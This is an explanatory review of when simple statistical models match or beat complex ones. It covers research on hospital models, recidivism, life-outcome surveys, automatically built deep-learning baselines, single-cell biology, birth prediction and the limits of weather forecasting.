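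Lin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World*, give a mathematical account of when a simple model should win after conditions change. Suppose a hospital trains two models on its own patients. A linear model can learn only straight-line relationships, while a flexible model also learns bends, such as a risk that jumps above a certain age. Both then move to a new hospital where the straight-line part still holds but the bend is only a fraction *a* as strong. If G is the average squared size of the original bend, the models' added errors there are:

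linear model: a²G

flexible model: (1 − a)²G

If the bend is 40% as strong in the new hospital, the linear model's added error is 0.16G and the flexible model's is 0.36G. The linear model is more accurate even though the bend is real and the flexible model has its direction right, because ignoring a weak bend adds less error than applying one that is much too strong. The models break even when the bend keeps 50% of its strength. That threshold rises if the flexible model also has more estimation error. If the extra error is 0.4G, the bend has to keep more than 70% of its strength for the flexible model to be more accurate.

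Poor measurement also makes nonlinear relationships harder to detect. Lin, Hou and colleagues consider a case where the true state, such as a patient's condition, and the measurement of it both follow bell curves. The weaker the correlation between the two, the faster the more complicated parts of the relationship between condition and outcome shrink in the measured data. With a correlation of 0.5, their formula implies that the straight-line part appears at half its strength, the squared part at a quarter and the cubed part at an eighth. A linear model may therefore capture most of what can be predicted from the test, even if the biology is far from linear.

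The result covers only changes in the bends between hospitals. If the straight-line relationship itself changes, a linear model will be wrong too. The result also assumes that both hospitals have the same mix of patients, and a flexible model trained on data from many hospitals might learn which bends are consistent across them.

In a well-known case, a proprietary tool from the software company Epic, widely used in US hospitals to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, failed when it was moved to new settings. In *Epistemic Compression* (2026), Steffen Lukas of the Charité hospital in Berlin reports that it scored 0.63 there, against 0.74 for qSOFA, a checklist of three bedside signs. The score is the chance that a method ranks a random patient who develops sepsis above a random one who does not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Lukas attributes the failure of such tools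 to their reliance on billing records and local habits of care, which differ between hospitals.

He took both figures from published studies but doesn't show that they cover the same patients, so the gap of 0.11 is only a rough guide. He also describes the failed tools as deep learning, but a plain weighted sum would have had the same problem if its inputs included billing records.

Lukas proposes a broader approach, epistemic compression, which matches a model's complexity to how long the patterns in its data will last and builds this limit on complexity into the model's structure. His clearest evidence comes from several models he trained on consumer loans from 2011 and 2012 and tested on loans from 2015 and 2016. The score of a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, fell from 0.720 to 0.681 on the same ranking scale, while the score of a formula with eight inputs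 rose by 0.020, to at least 0.694.

Lukas's intensive-care results are less convincing. A neural network that predicted deaths scored 0.954 on patients from its training period and 0.760 on patients from 2017 to 2019. A formula with nine inputs went from 0.733 to 0.739. Lukas considers the formula better because its score hardly changed, but a hospital trying to identify patients in danger would still have done better with the neural network.

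The same scoring rule affects his main result, which is that an index based on a field's stability and amount of data identified the better type of model in 13 of 15 fields. Ten of the fields were unstable or short of data, and he counts eight of those as wins for the simple method. On accuracy in the new conditions, the simple method won in six, tied in one and lost in three.

### Predicting who will reoffend

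People recruited online roughly tied with a commercial tool at predicting reoffending in a 2018 study that is often used to argue that complexity is pointless. US courts use the tool, COMPAS, to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. In *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, Dressel and Farid (2018) showed each participant short descriptions of 50 real defendants and asked who would reoffend within two years. The average participant was right 62% of the time. Pooling their answers raised this to 67%, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Court Software No Better Than Mechanical Turk at Predicting Repeat Crime*, compared with 65% for COMPAS.

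Dressel and Farid also found that a formula with two inputs, age and number of previous convictions, did about as well as COMPAS with its 137. COMPAS's maker, equivant, disputed that number in its *Official Response to Science Advances*, objecting that most of the 137 items describe a defendant's needs and are not used in the risk score. According to The Dartmouth (2018), the company put the real number at six, which would mean the study compared a simple formula with one only slightly more complex.

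A better reason to doubt the value of complexity is that Dressel and Farid tried to beat COMPAS with more elaborate models and failed. Dressel said in Route Fifty's *Study: Sentencing software just as bad at predicting recidivism as untrained volunteers* (2018) that they kept getting about 65% accuracy whatever they added. That may be the highest accuracy possible with the few facts they had about each defendant, and it is little evidence of how well someone could predict from a fuller file.

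In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment and then changed the conditions. Under the original conditions, they got nearly the same result as before. People were right 64% of the time, COMPAS 65%, and a formula the researchers fitted themselves 68%. But those conditions made the task easier for people, because participants learned after every case whether they had been right, which judges seldom do, and because about half of the defendants reoffended.

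Only 11% of the defendants went on to commit a violent crime. When the task was to predict which ones would, COMPAS and the fitted formula were right 89% of the time, which anyone could match by predicting that none of them would. People fell below this trivial baseline, with 83% accuracy when they got feedback and 60% when they didn't, even though the researchers had told them how rare such crimes were.

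Lin, Jung and colleagues therefore also looked at how well each method ranked people by risk. In one group of people on probation, 9% later went back to prison. Some participants saw ten extra facts about each person, on matters such as work and drug use. The half they ranked as riskiest included 58% of those who returned to prison, compared with the 50% expected from picking at random. The riskiest half included 74% when ranked by an existing risk tool and 80% when ranked by the researchers' formula. With only basic facts, people had ranked cases about as well as the formulas. The extra facts improved the formula's rankings but hardly changed people's rankings.

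The winning formula in this follow-up was a logistic regression, a weighted sum converted into a probability. Meehl and Dawes had recommended this kind of formula, so the result is not a victory for algorithms over simplicity, though it is sometimes read as one. The participants were members of the public, but Sunstein cited a finding that only 10% of judges outperformed an algorithm at bail decisions, which suggests that professionals have similar trouble.

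### When complexity pays

Simple rules can lose their advantage quickly when outcomes are less noisy. In the admissions example, if the irreducible error were 0.1 instead of 1, fitted weights would overtake equal ones after about 10 past students instead of 100. Dawes describes an experiment with no noise, in which people learned to estimate the value of ellipses that the experimenters had priced with a fixed formula based on size, shape and shade. Equal weights had a correlation of 0.97 with the true values, compared with 0.84 for people's estimates. But the formula multiplied the three qualities in pairs, which no weighted sum can copy exactly. A flexible model with enough examples could have learned the formula and made no errors.

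Large samples help complex models as long as old cases resemble new ones. Complex models won by a wide margin in all five stable fields that Lukas examined, including board games, machine translation and the shapes of proteins, though he included these fields partly because that result was already clear. He argues that in fields that change, data go out of date before anyone can collect enough. He estimates that intensive-care records lose half their usefulness in about three years, as treatments and record-keeping change.

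Large language models complicate this argument because they already have general knowledge. A model trained on thousands of medical papers might choose sensible variables and rough weights without data from a single local patient, much as an expert would. Lukas doubts that this knowledge will apply to hospitals with their own routines. He would rather have a language model suggest variables, a human expert remove the poor ones and a simple formula make the predictions. He predicts that in trials across several hospitals by 2029, large black-box models will often fail to beat simple clinical scores by 0.05 or more on the ranking scale. If they consistently beat those scores by 2031, he says, his framework is wrong.

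## How much do complex models gain over simple ones on real data?

In the Fragile Families Challenge, hundreds of researchers competed to predict six outcomes for American 15-year-olds and their families, including whether the child's main caregiver had lost a job. They used survey data collected from birth to age 9 on children born in large US cities between 1998 and 2000, many of them to unmarried parents. The organizers published the results in 2020. No entry was very accurate, and the best did only modestly better than a linear regression (a weighted sum with fitted weights) on four variables that an expert had picked.

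Six outcomes are too few to show whether the contest happened to pick ones that were unusually hard to predict. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues therefore used the same survey to predict 484 outcomes (*Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes*, 2026).

### Hundreds of predictions about the same families

The outcomes include household income, school suspensions, how often the teenager eats breakfast and whether the interviewer found the home dark inside. To predict them, the researchers had more than 15,000 variables from the first nine years, based on interviews with parents, teachers and the children.

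For each outcome, the researchers' software picked up to 50 variables strongly related to it and fitted 17 types of model, including linear regressions, decision trees and neural networks. Counting variations in settings, this came to as many as 15,160 models per outcome. The best of so many models will look good partly by luck, so the researchers chose it using some families and measured its accuracy on others.

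They report accuracy as R²:

R² = 1 − (model's squared error ÷ squared error from always predicting the average)

A perfect model has an R² of 1, and a model that does no better than predicting the average has an R² of 0. The median R² across the 484 outcomes was 0.03. At that level, a typical error is 98.5% as large as it would be from ignoring all 15,000 variables and predicting the average for every family (√0.97 ≈ 0.985). For 31% of the outcomes, the winning model did no better than predicting the average.

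Cantrell and colleagues then compared each winner with a regression on the single variable that had the strongest linear relationship with the outcome. The extra complexity raised R² by a median of 0.01. Even in the most predictable tenth of outcomes, where the winning models had a median R² of 0.35, the median gain was 0.06.

| Outcome at age 15 | R², one variable | R², winning complex model |
|---|---|---|
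| Caregiver married to the child's other parent | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Height | 0.33 | 0.62 |
| Body mass index | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Household income | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Number of other biological children in the household | 0.29 | 0.47 |
| Waist size | 0.48 | 0.40 |

The one-variable regression did better than the winning model for 31% of the outcomes, including waist size, even though it was itself one of the candidates. With so few families, the model that did best on the data used to choose it was often not the best on new families.

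For height, the winning model gained 0.29 over a regression that used only the child's sex. When Cantrell and colleagues added one obvious variable by hand, the child's height percentile at age 9, the regression's R² rose to 0.62, the same as the winning model's. They did not repeat this test for the number of other children in the household, where the gain was 0.18. A complex model may have found more there, or the baseline may just have needed a second variable.

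### What a small survey can hide

These results show that standard methods can predict little from this survey. They are weaker evidence that the upper limit on accuracy is itself low, because the sample is small. The researchers have used only half of the families so far, keeping the rest for a final check, and each model was trained on at most about 1,700 of them. By the same arithmetic as in the admissions example, estimating the weights for a regression on 50 variables adds an error of about 50/1,700, or 3% of the variance in the outcome. A real pattern spread thinly over 50 variables would have to explain more than that to improve predictions, and the median winning model explained only 3% in total.

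Data on more families would reduce this problem, but a larger dataset may contain less useful information. In a Dutch study that Cantrell and colleagues cite, a small survey predicted births better than the national registers did, largely because it recorded whether people intended to have children.

Having specialists in, say, teenage health build the models instead of an automated procedure probably wouldn't have changed the results much. Five of the outcomes were also in the Fragile Families Challenge, where whole teams had worked on them, and the automated models did about as well as the winning entries. Cantrell and colleagues also predicted six years ahead, while social services often need predictions for the next few weeks or months, which are probably easier. But their models didn't have to work for children growing up in different periods, because all the children were about the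 same age and took part in the same surveys.

How predictable life appears also depends on which outcomes are measured. Outcomes that combined several answers into one scale had a median R² of 0.06, compared with 0.02 for the rest, probably because the quirks of individual answers partly cancel out. Outcomes about parents alone had a median of 0.11, compared with 0.02 for those about the teenagers alone. A list with more questions about parents' finances would therefore have produced a higher overall median.

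### Deep learning against a quick alternative

Complex models might gain more in the laboratory sciences, where measurements are often better and relationships more intricate. *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines* (Ellington, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers 36 prediction tasks from papers in *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and related journals. Each of those papers introduced a deep learning method, which uses a neural network with many layers. The tasks include predicting how well a compound dissolves, how tightly a drug binds to a protein and what type a neuron is.

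For each task, the researchers had a language model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, build a competitor from the same training data. Claude could run one script for up to 30 minutes on ordinary processors, and could not use any network that someone had already trained. The researchers repeated this five times per task and scored the results with a measure they call simple baseline strength:

strength = (baseline's score − trivial score) ÷ (deep learning score − trivial score)

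The trivial score usually comes from giving the same answer every time, such as the average. A strength of 0 means the baseline did no better than the trivial score, and a strength of 1 means it matched the published network.

In one task, the goal is to work out how hard a person's fingers are pressing from electrodes in the muscles. The trivial predictor had a typical error of 5.59 and the published network 1.95. Claude's baseline had a strength of 1.01, which implies an error of about 1.91. Since lower errors are better, both subtractions run the other way round:

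(5.59 − 1.91) ÷ (5.59 − 1.95) = 3.68 ÷ 3.64 = 1.01

Across the 36 tasks, the median strength was 95.5% and the mean was 85.7%. Claude's baselines matched or beat the published network on 12 tasks. In 23 of the 180 attempts, the script crashed without producing usable predictions. Counting these attempts as zero lowers the mean to 79.6% but doesn't change the median.

The instructions asked for a reasonable model, not a simple one, and some of these baselines were not simple. Of the 157 scripts that worked, 85 used gradient-boosted trees, which add together many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before. PyTorch, a toolkit for building neural networks, appeared in 47. The study therefore shows that a purpose-built network often improves little on standard methods that a competent programmer could run in half an hour, but not that a formula with equal weights would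 have done as well.

Claude also had some help from the documentation it read, which gave the published score for at least 23 of the 36 tasks. It may also have seen some of the papers or data during training. Knowing the published scores probably helped little, because Claude could run only one script, but knowing the data could have helped more. Ellington and colleagues also took the networks' scores from the papers and did not rerun the networks under the same conditions.

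In the finger task, the documentation gave a more valuable hint: fit a separate model for each person and each direction of movement. When the researchers gave Claude the paper and the data but not that documentation, the strength of its baseline fell from 1.01 to 0.15. Dawes had found that the skill in building a simple formula is in choosing what to measure, but here much of the skill was in knowing how to divide up the problem.

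A strength of 95.5% can also mean very different things. In one task, predicting the energies of molecules, the trivial error was 7.74 and the network's was 0.11. A baseline that recovered 95.5% of that improvement would have an error of 0.45, about four times the network's, and a chemist might find it useless. In another, predicting how well compounds dissolve, the trivial error was 1.10 and the network's was 0.95. A baseline with the same strength would have an error of 0.96, and hardly anyone would notice the difference.

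### The dispute over single cells

Researchers now openly dispute the value of complex models in cell biology. Biologists learn what genes do by turning them up or down and measuring how the activity of other genes changes. They cannot test every combination, since 20,000 genes make about 200 million pairs. Several groups have therefore built foundation models, which are large networks trained on data from millions of cells, and hope to use them to predict the results of experiments nobody has run.

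*Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) tested five foundation models and two other deep learning models. The main data came from an experiment that increased the activity of 100 genes individually and 124 pairs of genes. The models learned from the results for all the single genes and half of the pairs, then predicted the results for the other 62 pairs.

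The baseline predicted the effect of turning up two genes by adding their separate effects. Suppose a gene has an activity of 5 (on a logarithmic scale) in untouched cells, 6 when gene A is turned up and 5.5 when gene B is. The baseline predicts 6 + 5.5 − 5 = 6.5 when both are turned up. All seven models had substantially larger errors than this baseline, even though it uses no data on pairs of genes turned up together.

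This baseline assumes that the effects of two genes add up, so it can never predict an interaction between them. Interactions are a large part of why researchers test pairs of genes, so a complex model ought to be most useful for predicting them. But when Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues tested how well the models identified interactions, none did better than a baseline that assumes the cell does not change.

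In a second test, the models had to predict the effects of turning down single genes that had not been turned down in the training data. None of the deep learning models consistently beat a baseline that always predicts the average response. A linear model trained on the same kind of experiment in a different cell line did best. This more relevant data improved predictions more than data from millions of ordinary cells, which had helped very little.

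### Did the scoring favour the average?

Miller and colleagues defend deep learning in *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics* (2025), arguing that common measures, including squared error, often fail to separate informative predictions from uninformative ones.

A simple example shows how this could happen. Suppose that almost any interference with a cell puts it under stress, which changes the activity of the same hundred genes, and that turning down one particular gene also raises the activity of 5 others by 1 unit each. The average response gets the stress right and misses those 5, for a total squared error of 5. A model that correctly predicts all 5 but is off by 0.1 on each of 1,000 genes has a total squared error of 1,000 × 0.1² = 10. The average has the lower error, although it contains no information about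 what this particular gene does.

Miller and colleagues tested 13 measures on 14 datasets, using predictions that ought to score well and others that ought to score badly. On the measures that separated the two, which mostly gave more weight to certain genes or used rankings, deep learning models beat the average and the linear baselines. In some cases they also beat the sum for pairs of genes. *Diversity by Design* (2025) likewise warns that some measures reward models for predicting much the same response to everything.

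The critics accept part of this. In a 2025 talk at the European Molecular Biology Laboratory (EMBL), Ahlmann-Eltze and Huber discussed how general differences between treated and untreated cells inflate one popular measure. But they had already tried several measures in their own study and reached the same conclusion with each.

Later results are mixed. Arc Institute, a Californian research institute, ran a contest in which more than 1,200 teams submitted predictions. Its *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* reports that models did not yet consistently beat naive baselines across all measures, but did improve significantly at telling the effects of different genes apart and at identifying which genes respond. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a review of the field, describes the question as open and recommends choosing measures to suit the intended use. That seems right,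 because a drug company looking for the gene with a particular effect needs a good ranking, and a model with a larger squared error could still be better for that purpose.

Simple and complex models could tie even if both had room to improve. In *The Delta Gap* (2026), a trivial linear baseline beat all the deep learning variants on one dataset. Another method in the study predicts a gene's effect by looking up genes with similar effects in the training data. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.21 with the actual changes. The correlation rose to 0.59 when the researchers used the true answers to choose which genes to look up. A real forecaster can't see the answers, so 0.59 may be out of reach. But the training data contained much better matches than the method found, which suggests that a better model could improve on both the simple and complex ones.

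### Recognizing a cell

Another task for foundation models of cells is identifying a cell's type. In *Simple models outperform single-cell foundation models on downstream benchmarks*, Souza and Mehta (2026) compared several of these models with a method that has no adjustable settings. The method ranks the genes in each cell by activity, averages the cells of each known type into a profile, and assigns a new cell to the closest profile after adjusting for how similar the profiles are to each other.

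The researchers trained the methods on testis cells from one mammal species and tested how well they identified cell types in other species, using eight species ranging from humans to platypuses. They scored the methods from 0 to 1 on a measure that penalizes both missed cells and false alarms and counts every cell type equally. The simple method averaged 0.679, compared with 0.639 for Geneformer, the highest-scoring foundation model, and 0.515 for TranscriptFormer, whose developers had used 1,000 specialized chips to train it on more than 100 million cells.

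Human tissues, which have many closely related cell types, were harder for the simple method. Souza and Mehta had to add steps that selected informative genes and filtered out noise, and even then their method scored 0.887 against TranscriptFormer's 0.911. TranscriptFormer's shortfall from a perfect score was about a fifth smaller. Souza and Mehta used the foundation models as released, and further training on the task might have improved them.

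### When the data contain the answer

Souza and Mehta explain why the same kind of network can work much better on proteins than on gene activity in single cells. A protein is a chain of building blocks that folds into a three-dimensional shape. The order of the blocks contains almost all the information needed to determine that shape, and scientists can read that order very accurately. Measurements of gene activity in a single cell are noisy and miss many active genes. They also leave out signals from the cell's surroundings, which affect much of what the cell does.

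For protein structure, the irreducible error is small, but the rule that connects the sequence to the shape is too complicated for a weighted sum to capture. This is why AlphaFold could improve so much on earlier methods, while networks trained on family surveys could not. The survey models may be just as good at finding complicated patterns, but there are far fewer patterns to find, or too few families in the data to find them.

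Some of the tasks in Ellington and colleagues' study resemble protein folding. Claude's baselines recovered less than half of the deep learning gain on six tasks, including predicting where in a cell a protein ends up, whether two strands of DNA will bind and how much energy a molecule has. The inputs for all six were raw sequences, atomic coordinates or written descriptions of structures, rather than a table of preselected measurements. Deep networks are good at learning which features of such raw data matter.

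Complex models do not always have an advantage on raw data, however. Claude's baselines matched or came close to the published networks on several other tasks with the same kinds of input, such as predicting how RNA folds back on itself. The ban on pretrained networks and the 30-minute limit also probably hurt the baselines most on raw data, so the six failures may overstate what is needed to do well.

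### A challenge to decision trees

For a long time, deep learning was least useful on ordinary tables, with a row for each person and a column for each fact, and gradient-boosted trees usually did better. Tabular foundation models such as TabPFN have changed that. TabPFN's developers train it on huge numbers of artificial tables so that it learns the patterns that tables tend to have. Given a new table, it uses the rows with known outcomes to predict the missing outcomes, without further training.

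Schnurr, Sarnthein and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting Linear-Time Architectures for Tabular In-Context Learning*, compared recent versions with CatBoost, a leading program for boosted trees. They used the ranking scale on which 0.5 is no better than guessing:

| Datasets | CatBoost | TabPFN v2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenML-CC18, cut to 1,000 rows | 0.883 | 0.899 |
| TabArena, including larger tables | 0.823 | 0.838 |

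The researchers cut every table to at most 20 columns, so the results may differ on wider ones. A gain of about 0.015 could be useful to a bank that screens a million loans, but it is far smaller than AlphaFold's lead in predicting protein structures.

Cantrell and colleagues did not test tabular foundation models, but they say that one, TabPFN, might predict life outcomes more accurately than the methods they used. This is plausible because TabPFN starts with a prior about which patterns are likely, so it should need data on fewer families to detect a real one. That could reduce the learning error, but not the irreducible error.

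### Specialized models and language models

Nearly all the complex models in these comparisons are specialized. A network trained on the family survey has learned only about those families, and a model of gene activity hasn't been trained on biology textbooks. General language models such as Claude or GPT-6 are trained on a great deal of text and can search for more. A language model forecasting an election can use that morning's news, so the poor results of survey models are weak evidence of how well it will do.

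General knowledge does not make up for missing data either. Ellington and colleagues tested Claude on nine tasks while limiting the information it received. With the full paper and all the training data, the median strength of its baselines was 0.88. With only the paper's abstract and a tenth of the training rows, it was 0.62. When Claude had the abstract and the cases to predict but no training data, and so had to rely on what it already knew, the median was 0.17. Its general knowledge helped, but most of its success came from writing a program that learned from the data.

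A language model could therefore forecast elections very well and still be poor at predicting a particular teenager's grades. Researchers have begun to use language models to predict life outcomes, but Cantrell and colleagues did not include them. We therefore can't tell from their study whether a language model that read a family's survey answers as text would predict better than a regression on one variable.

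## How can a limit in the world be told from a weakness in the model?

Every method that researchers tried on the Fragile Families survey predicted most outcomes poorly. That may be because chance decides much of what happens to a child between the ages of 9 and 15. But all the methods learned from the same survey answers. If the survey left out something important, all of them would have predicted poorly even if the children's lives were predictable.

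The earlier example of incumbents shows how missing information can look like a ceiling. A hundred teams that knew only that incumbents win 70% of the races would all end up with a Brier score of about 0.21, whatever their methods and however much computing power they had. Suppose someone then finds out which incumbents are under investigation, and this splits the races evenly into those where the incumbent has a 90% chance and those where the chance is 50%. The best expected score is now:

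½ × (0.9 × 0.1) + ½ × (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.045 + 0.125 = 0.17

The races have not changed. The best expected score would fall again, from 0.17 to 0.125, if a good local poll could sort the 50% races into equal numbers of 80% and 20% races.

Methods can also share a flaw. If all hundred teams trained their models on data from a decade when incumbents were unusually popular, the models would all be overconfident about incumbents now, and their agreement would not be evidence that they were right. Researchers therefore need more than a long list of failures to estimate a ceiling on accuracy.

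### Comparing near-identical cases

The most direct approach is to find pairs of cases that are identical on everything the forecaster knows and see how often their outcomes differ. If the favourite has a 70% chance in each of two matched races, the outcomes will differ with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. Half of that, 0.21, is the irreducible squared error. With enough matched pairs, a researcher could measure the limit on accuracy without building a model.

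Good matches become scarce as more facts are compared. Thirty yes-or-no facts can distinguish a billion kinds of people, so in practice the pairs match only roughly. Their outcomes then differ partly for reasons a forecaster could have known, which makes the irreducible error look larger than it is.

Meteorologists had the same problem when they considered forecasting the weather by looking for a past day that closely resembled today. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that this would take about 10³⁰ years of records. Such estimates made many scientists doubt that anyone could forecast the weather well from data alone, but the estimate mostly reflected the weakness of one method. AI models now forecast well from about 40 years of records, because they learn how one day's weather leads to the next and don't need a close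 match.

### Simulating the part that chance plays

When scientists understand a chance process well, they can simulate it to see how accurate a perfectly informed forecaster would be. Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026) did this in *Births are difficult to predict* for a contest in which 147 researchers used data up to the end of 2020 to try to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023.

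The contest had two parts. In one, 41 teams submitted 69 models based on a survey that covered health, values, relationships and whether people wanted children. The organizers knew the outcomes for 1,382 of the people surveyed. In the other, 12 teams produced 11 models from government registers of nearly 6 million people, which recorded their income, work, housing and relatives. The organizers held back about 30% of the households in each part to score the models.

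Most people don't have a child in any given three years, so a model that always predicted "no" would be right about 85% of the people in the registers. The organizers therefore used the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of predicted births that happened) with recall (the share of actual births that the model predicted):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A perfect model has an F1 score of 1, and a model that never predicts a birth scores 0. The best register model had a precision of 55% and a recall of 64%, so its F1 score was 2 × 0.55 × 0.64 ÷ (0.55 + 0.64) = 0.59. The best survey model had about the same recall, 66%, but a precision of 91%, and scored 0.76.

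| | Survey | Registers |
|---|---|---|
| People available for training | 987 | about 4 million |
| Share who had a child | 22% | 15% |
| F1, regression on basic demographic facts | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| F1, regression on stated intentions | 0.64 | not recorded |
| F1, best model | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| F1, simulated ceiling | 0.86–0.94 | 0.88–0.96 |

Gradient-boosted trees won both parts. A transformer trained on people's life histories scored 0.57 on the registers, as did a language model fine-tuned on the same kind of history written as text. In the survey part, only 38% of the models did better than a regression based on what people had said about wanting children. The regressions may have scored lower than they could have, because they predicted a birth only when its probability was above 50%, while several teams adjusted that cut-off to raise their scores.

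To estimate the ceiling, Sivak and colleagues created artificial people with the ages, partners and intentions of real women in the survey. Those who had a partner and wanted a child tried to conceive every month. Chance determined how fertile they were, when they conceived and whether the pregnancy ended in a birth. Everyone else remained childless during the three years, except for a few with partners whose contraception failed. The researchers then predicted the simulated births with a regression on age, partnership and intention. Apart from chance, nothing else affected births in the simulation, so the regression's errors could come only from chance.

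The ceiling depends on the share of births that come from failed contraception. At 1%, it is 0.94 for the survey and 0.96 for the registers. At 17%, the estimated share of all Dutch births that are unplanned, the ceiling is 0.86 for the survey and 0.88 for the registers.

So there was a ceiling that nobody had reached. To reach it, the best survey model would have needed to raise its recall from 66% to somewhere between 83% and 99% without losing precision. Across all rounds of the contest, the teams had raised recall by only 8 percentage points.

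The gap is clearest for the registers, because the survey models were scored on only 395 people. With so small a sample, the best survey model's true F1 score could plausibly be anywhere from 0.68 to 0.83, and the lower estimate of the survey ceiling could be as low as 0.81.

The real ceiling is also probably lower than the simulated one. Real people change their minds, separate and put off trying for a child, often because of events nobody could foresee, and the simulation left all of this out. But it also treats differences in fertility as pure chance, when genetic or medical data might predict some of them. Sivak and colleagues think that, on balance, they have underestimated the role of chance.

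### When very different methods agree

If trees, transformers and language models all reach about the same accuracy, they may have reached the ceiling, but the similarity alone doesn't prove it. The register results fit this pattern. The scores were close together, and the five best models all missed the same 21% of the people who had a child. Combining models didn't help, and more data brought only marginal gains after about 100,000 people.

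But births could be predicted more accurately than the register models predicted them. For people with both kinds of data, adding the register model's predictions to the survey model raised its F1 score from 0.63 to 0.68, so each source contained information that the other lacked. Two of the survey models became much less accurate when the researchers removed the questions about wanting children.

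The raw F1 scores of 0.76 and 0.59 exaggerate the survey's advantage, because a high score is easier to get when births are more common. After the researchers adjusted for this, the survey model scored 0.63. It still had the lower squared error when they tested both models on the same people.

The agreement among the register models is decent evidence that the teams had found most of what standard methods can find in the registers, but it is not evidence of how well someone could predict births with other information.

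### How fast small errors grow

In weather forecasting, the main argument for a limit comes from physics rather than from poor forecasts. The atmosphere is chaotic, so tiny differences between two starting states grow until the weather is completely different. Meteorologists can't find two identical days to compare, but they can run a model twice from almost the same starting state and see how long the runs stay alike.

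Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?*, compared runs of the main model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) that started from slightly different conditions. When the starting differences were as large as the errors in today's measurements, it took 10 to 12 days for the runs to become about as different as randomly chosen states of the weather. With starting differences a tenth as large, it took 14 or 15 days. The researchers concluded that day-to-day weather outside the tropics can be predicted at most about two weeks ahead. Forecasts at the time were useful for about 10 days, up from 7 days thirty years earlier.

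They found that a simple equation fits the growth of the error well. If ε is the squared error as a share of its maximum, then:

growth in ε per day = (aε + b)(1 − ε)

Here *a* is the rate at which existing errors multiply, and *b* is the constant rate at which small-scale processes such as thunderstorms add new error. The last factor stops the growth once the forecast is no better than a random guess.

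The limit depends on *b*. The table shows how many days ε takes to reach 50% when *a* is 0.5 (an illustrative value).

| Starting error (ε) | Days if b = 0.001 | Days if b = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.8 | 9.2 |
| 0.1% | 11.6 | 13.8 |
| 0.01% | 12.3 | 18.4 |
| Zero | 12.4 | no limit |

Every tenfold cut in the starting value of ε adds another 4.6 days if *b* is zero, but if *b* is even slightly above zero, further cuts soon add very little, and perfect measurements would give almost no more time than very good ones.

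The two-week estimate applies to large weather systems. Zhang and colleagues put the limit at under three days for features less than 200 km across. They assume that errors grow in the model as they do in the real atmosphere. A second, more detailed model gave similar results, but they could run only one pair of ten-day simulations with it. *Reply to "Comments on 'What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?'"* (2020) responds to other scientists who questioned the experiments.

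AI has since moved forecasts closer to the two-week mark. ECMWF began issuing AI forecasts alongside those of its physics model in 2025. *Forecast performance 2025* (Haiden and Chevallier) reports that the AI's errors are typically 5% to 15% lower than the physics model's in the medium range (up to about two weeks), and that its rain forecasts are as good as the physics model's made half a day to a day later. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that its model predicts tropical cyclones three days ahead as well as earlier models did two days ahead, which the company equates to about a decade of progress. Physics models still predict record-breaking extremes better, according to *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026).

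If AI and physics models eventually stop improving at the same point, that will be weaker evidence of a limit on weather prediction than it might seem. Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* that the leading AI models learn from reconstructions of past weather made with physics models, and usually take their starting conditions from physics models too. The AI models could therefore inherit some of the physics models' errors.

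### Is two weeks really the limit?

Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, challenge the two-week figure using GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind. They ran a forecast, compared it with the actual weather, adjusted the starting conditions to reduce the error, and repeated this many times. The adjustments were about as large as ordinary measurement errors. Across 732 start times in 2020, this reduced the error ten days ahead by an average of 86%. In 61 forecasts that they tuned against 32 days of weather, useful skill lasted 27.5 days.

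Nobody could have made these forecasts in advance, because finding the right starting conditions required knowing the next month's weather. Vonich and Hakim present the result as proof that such starting conditions exist, and say that finding them in real time is an open problem.

The tuning may have corrected faults in GraphCast as well as errors in the measurements. When the researchers gave the tuned starting conditions to Pangu-Weather, another AI model, the error four days ahead fell by 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast, partly because Pangu-Weather could not use all the adjusted data. Vonich and Hakim doubt that the tuning merely exploited quirks of GraphCast, partly because the average adjustment made physical sense. It strengthened the circulation of air in the tropics, which other research suggests the original data understated. But adding that average adjustment to every forecast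 reduced the error by only 1% to 2%, so nearly all the improvement came from changes tailored to a particular start time.

GraphCast also behaves more like the right-hand column of the table, where *b* is zero. Its small errors grow steadily, without the rapid early growth seen in physics models. Vonich and Hakim suggest that the real atmosphere may be similar, with small-scale errors only weakly affecting large weather systems.

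Hassanzadeh and colleagues trace the missing error growth to the training data, which leave out small, fast processes. They trained 12 neural networks of the same design on a simplified mathematical version of the atmosphere. The networks trained on every process reproduced the rapid growth, but their forecasts of the large-scale patterns were about seven times worse than those of networks trained only on a coarse version. Official versions of Pangu-Weather showed the same trade-off. The one that advances 24 hours at a time gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days, and the one that advances an hour at a time for only 2 days.

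They conclude that AI models learn the average effect of small processes without inheriting the errors those processes create. This would also help explain how ECMWF's AI model can beat its physics model on a much coarser grid, with points 31 km apart instead of 9, according to ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*.

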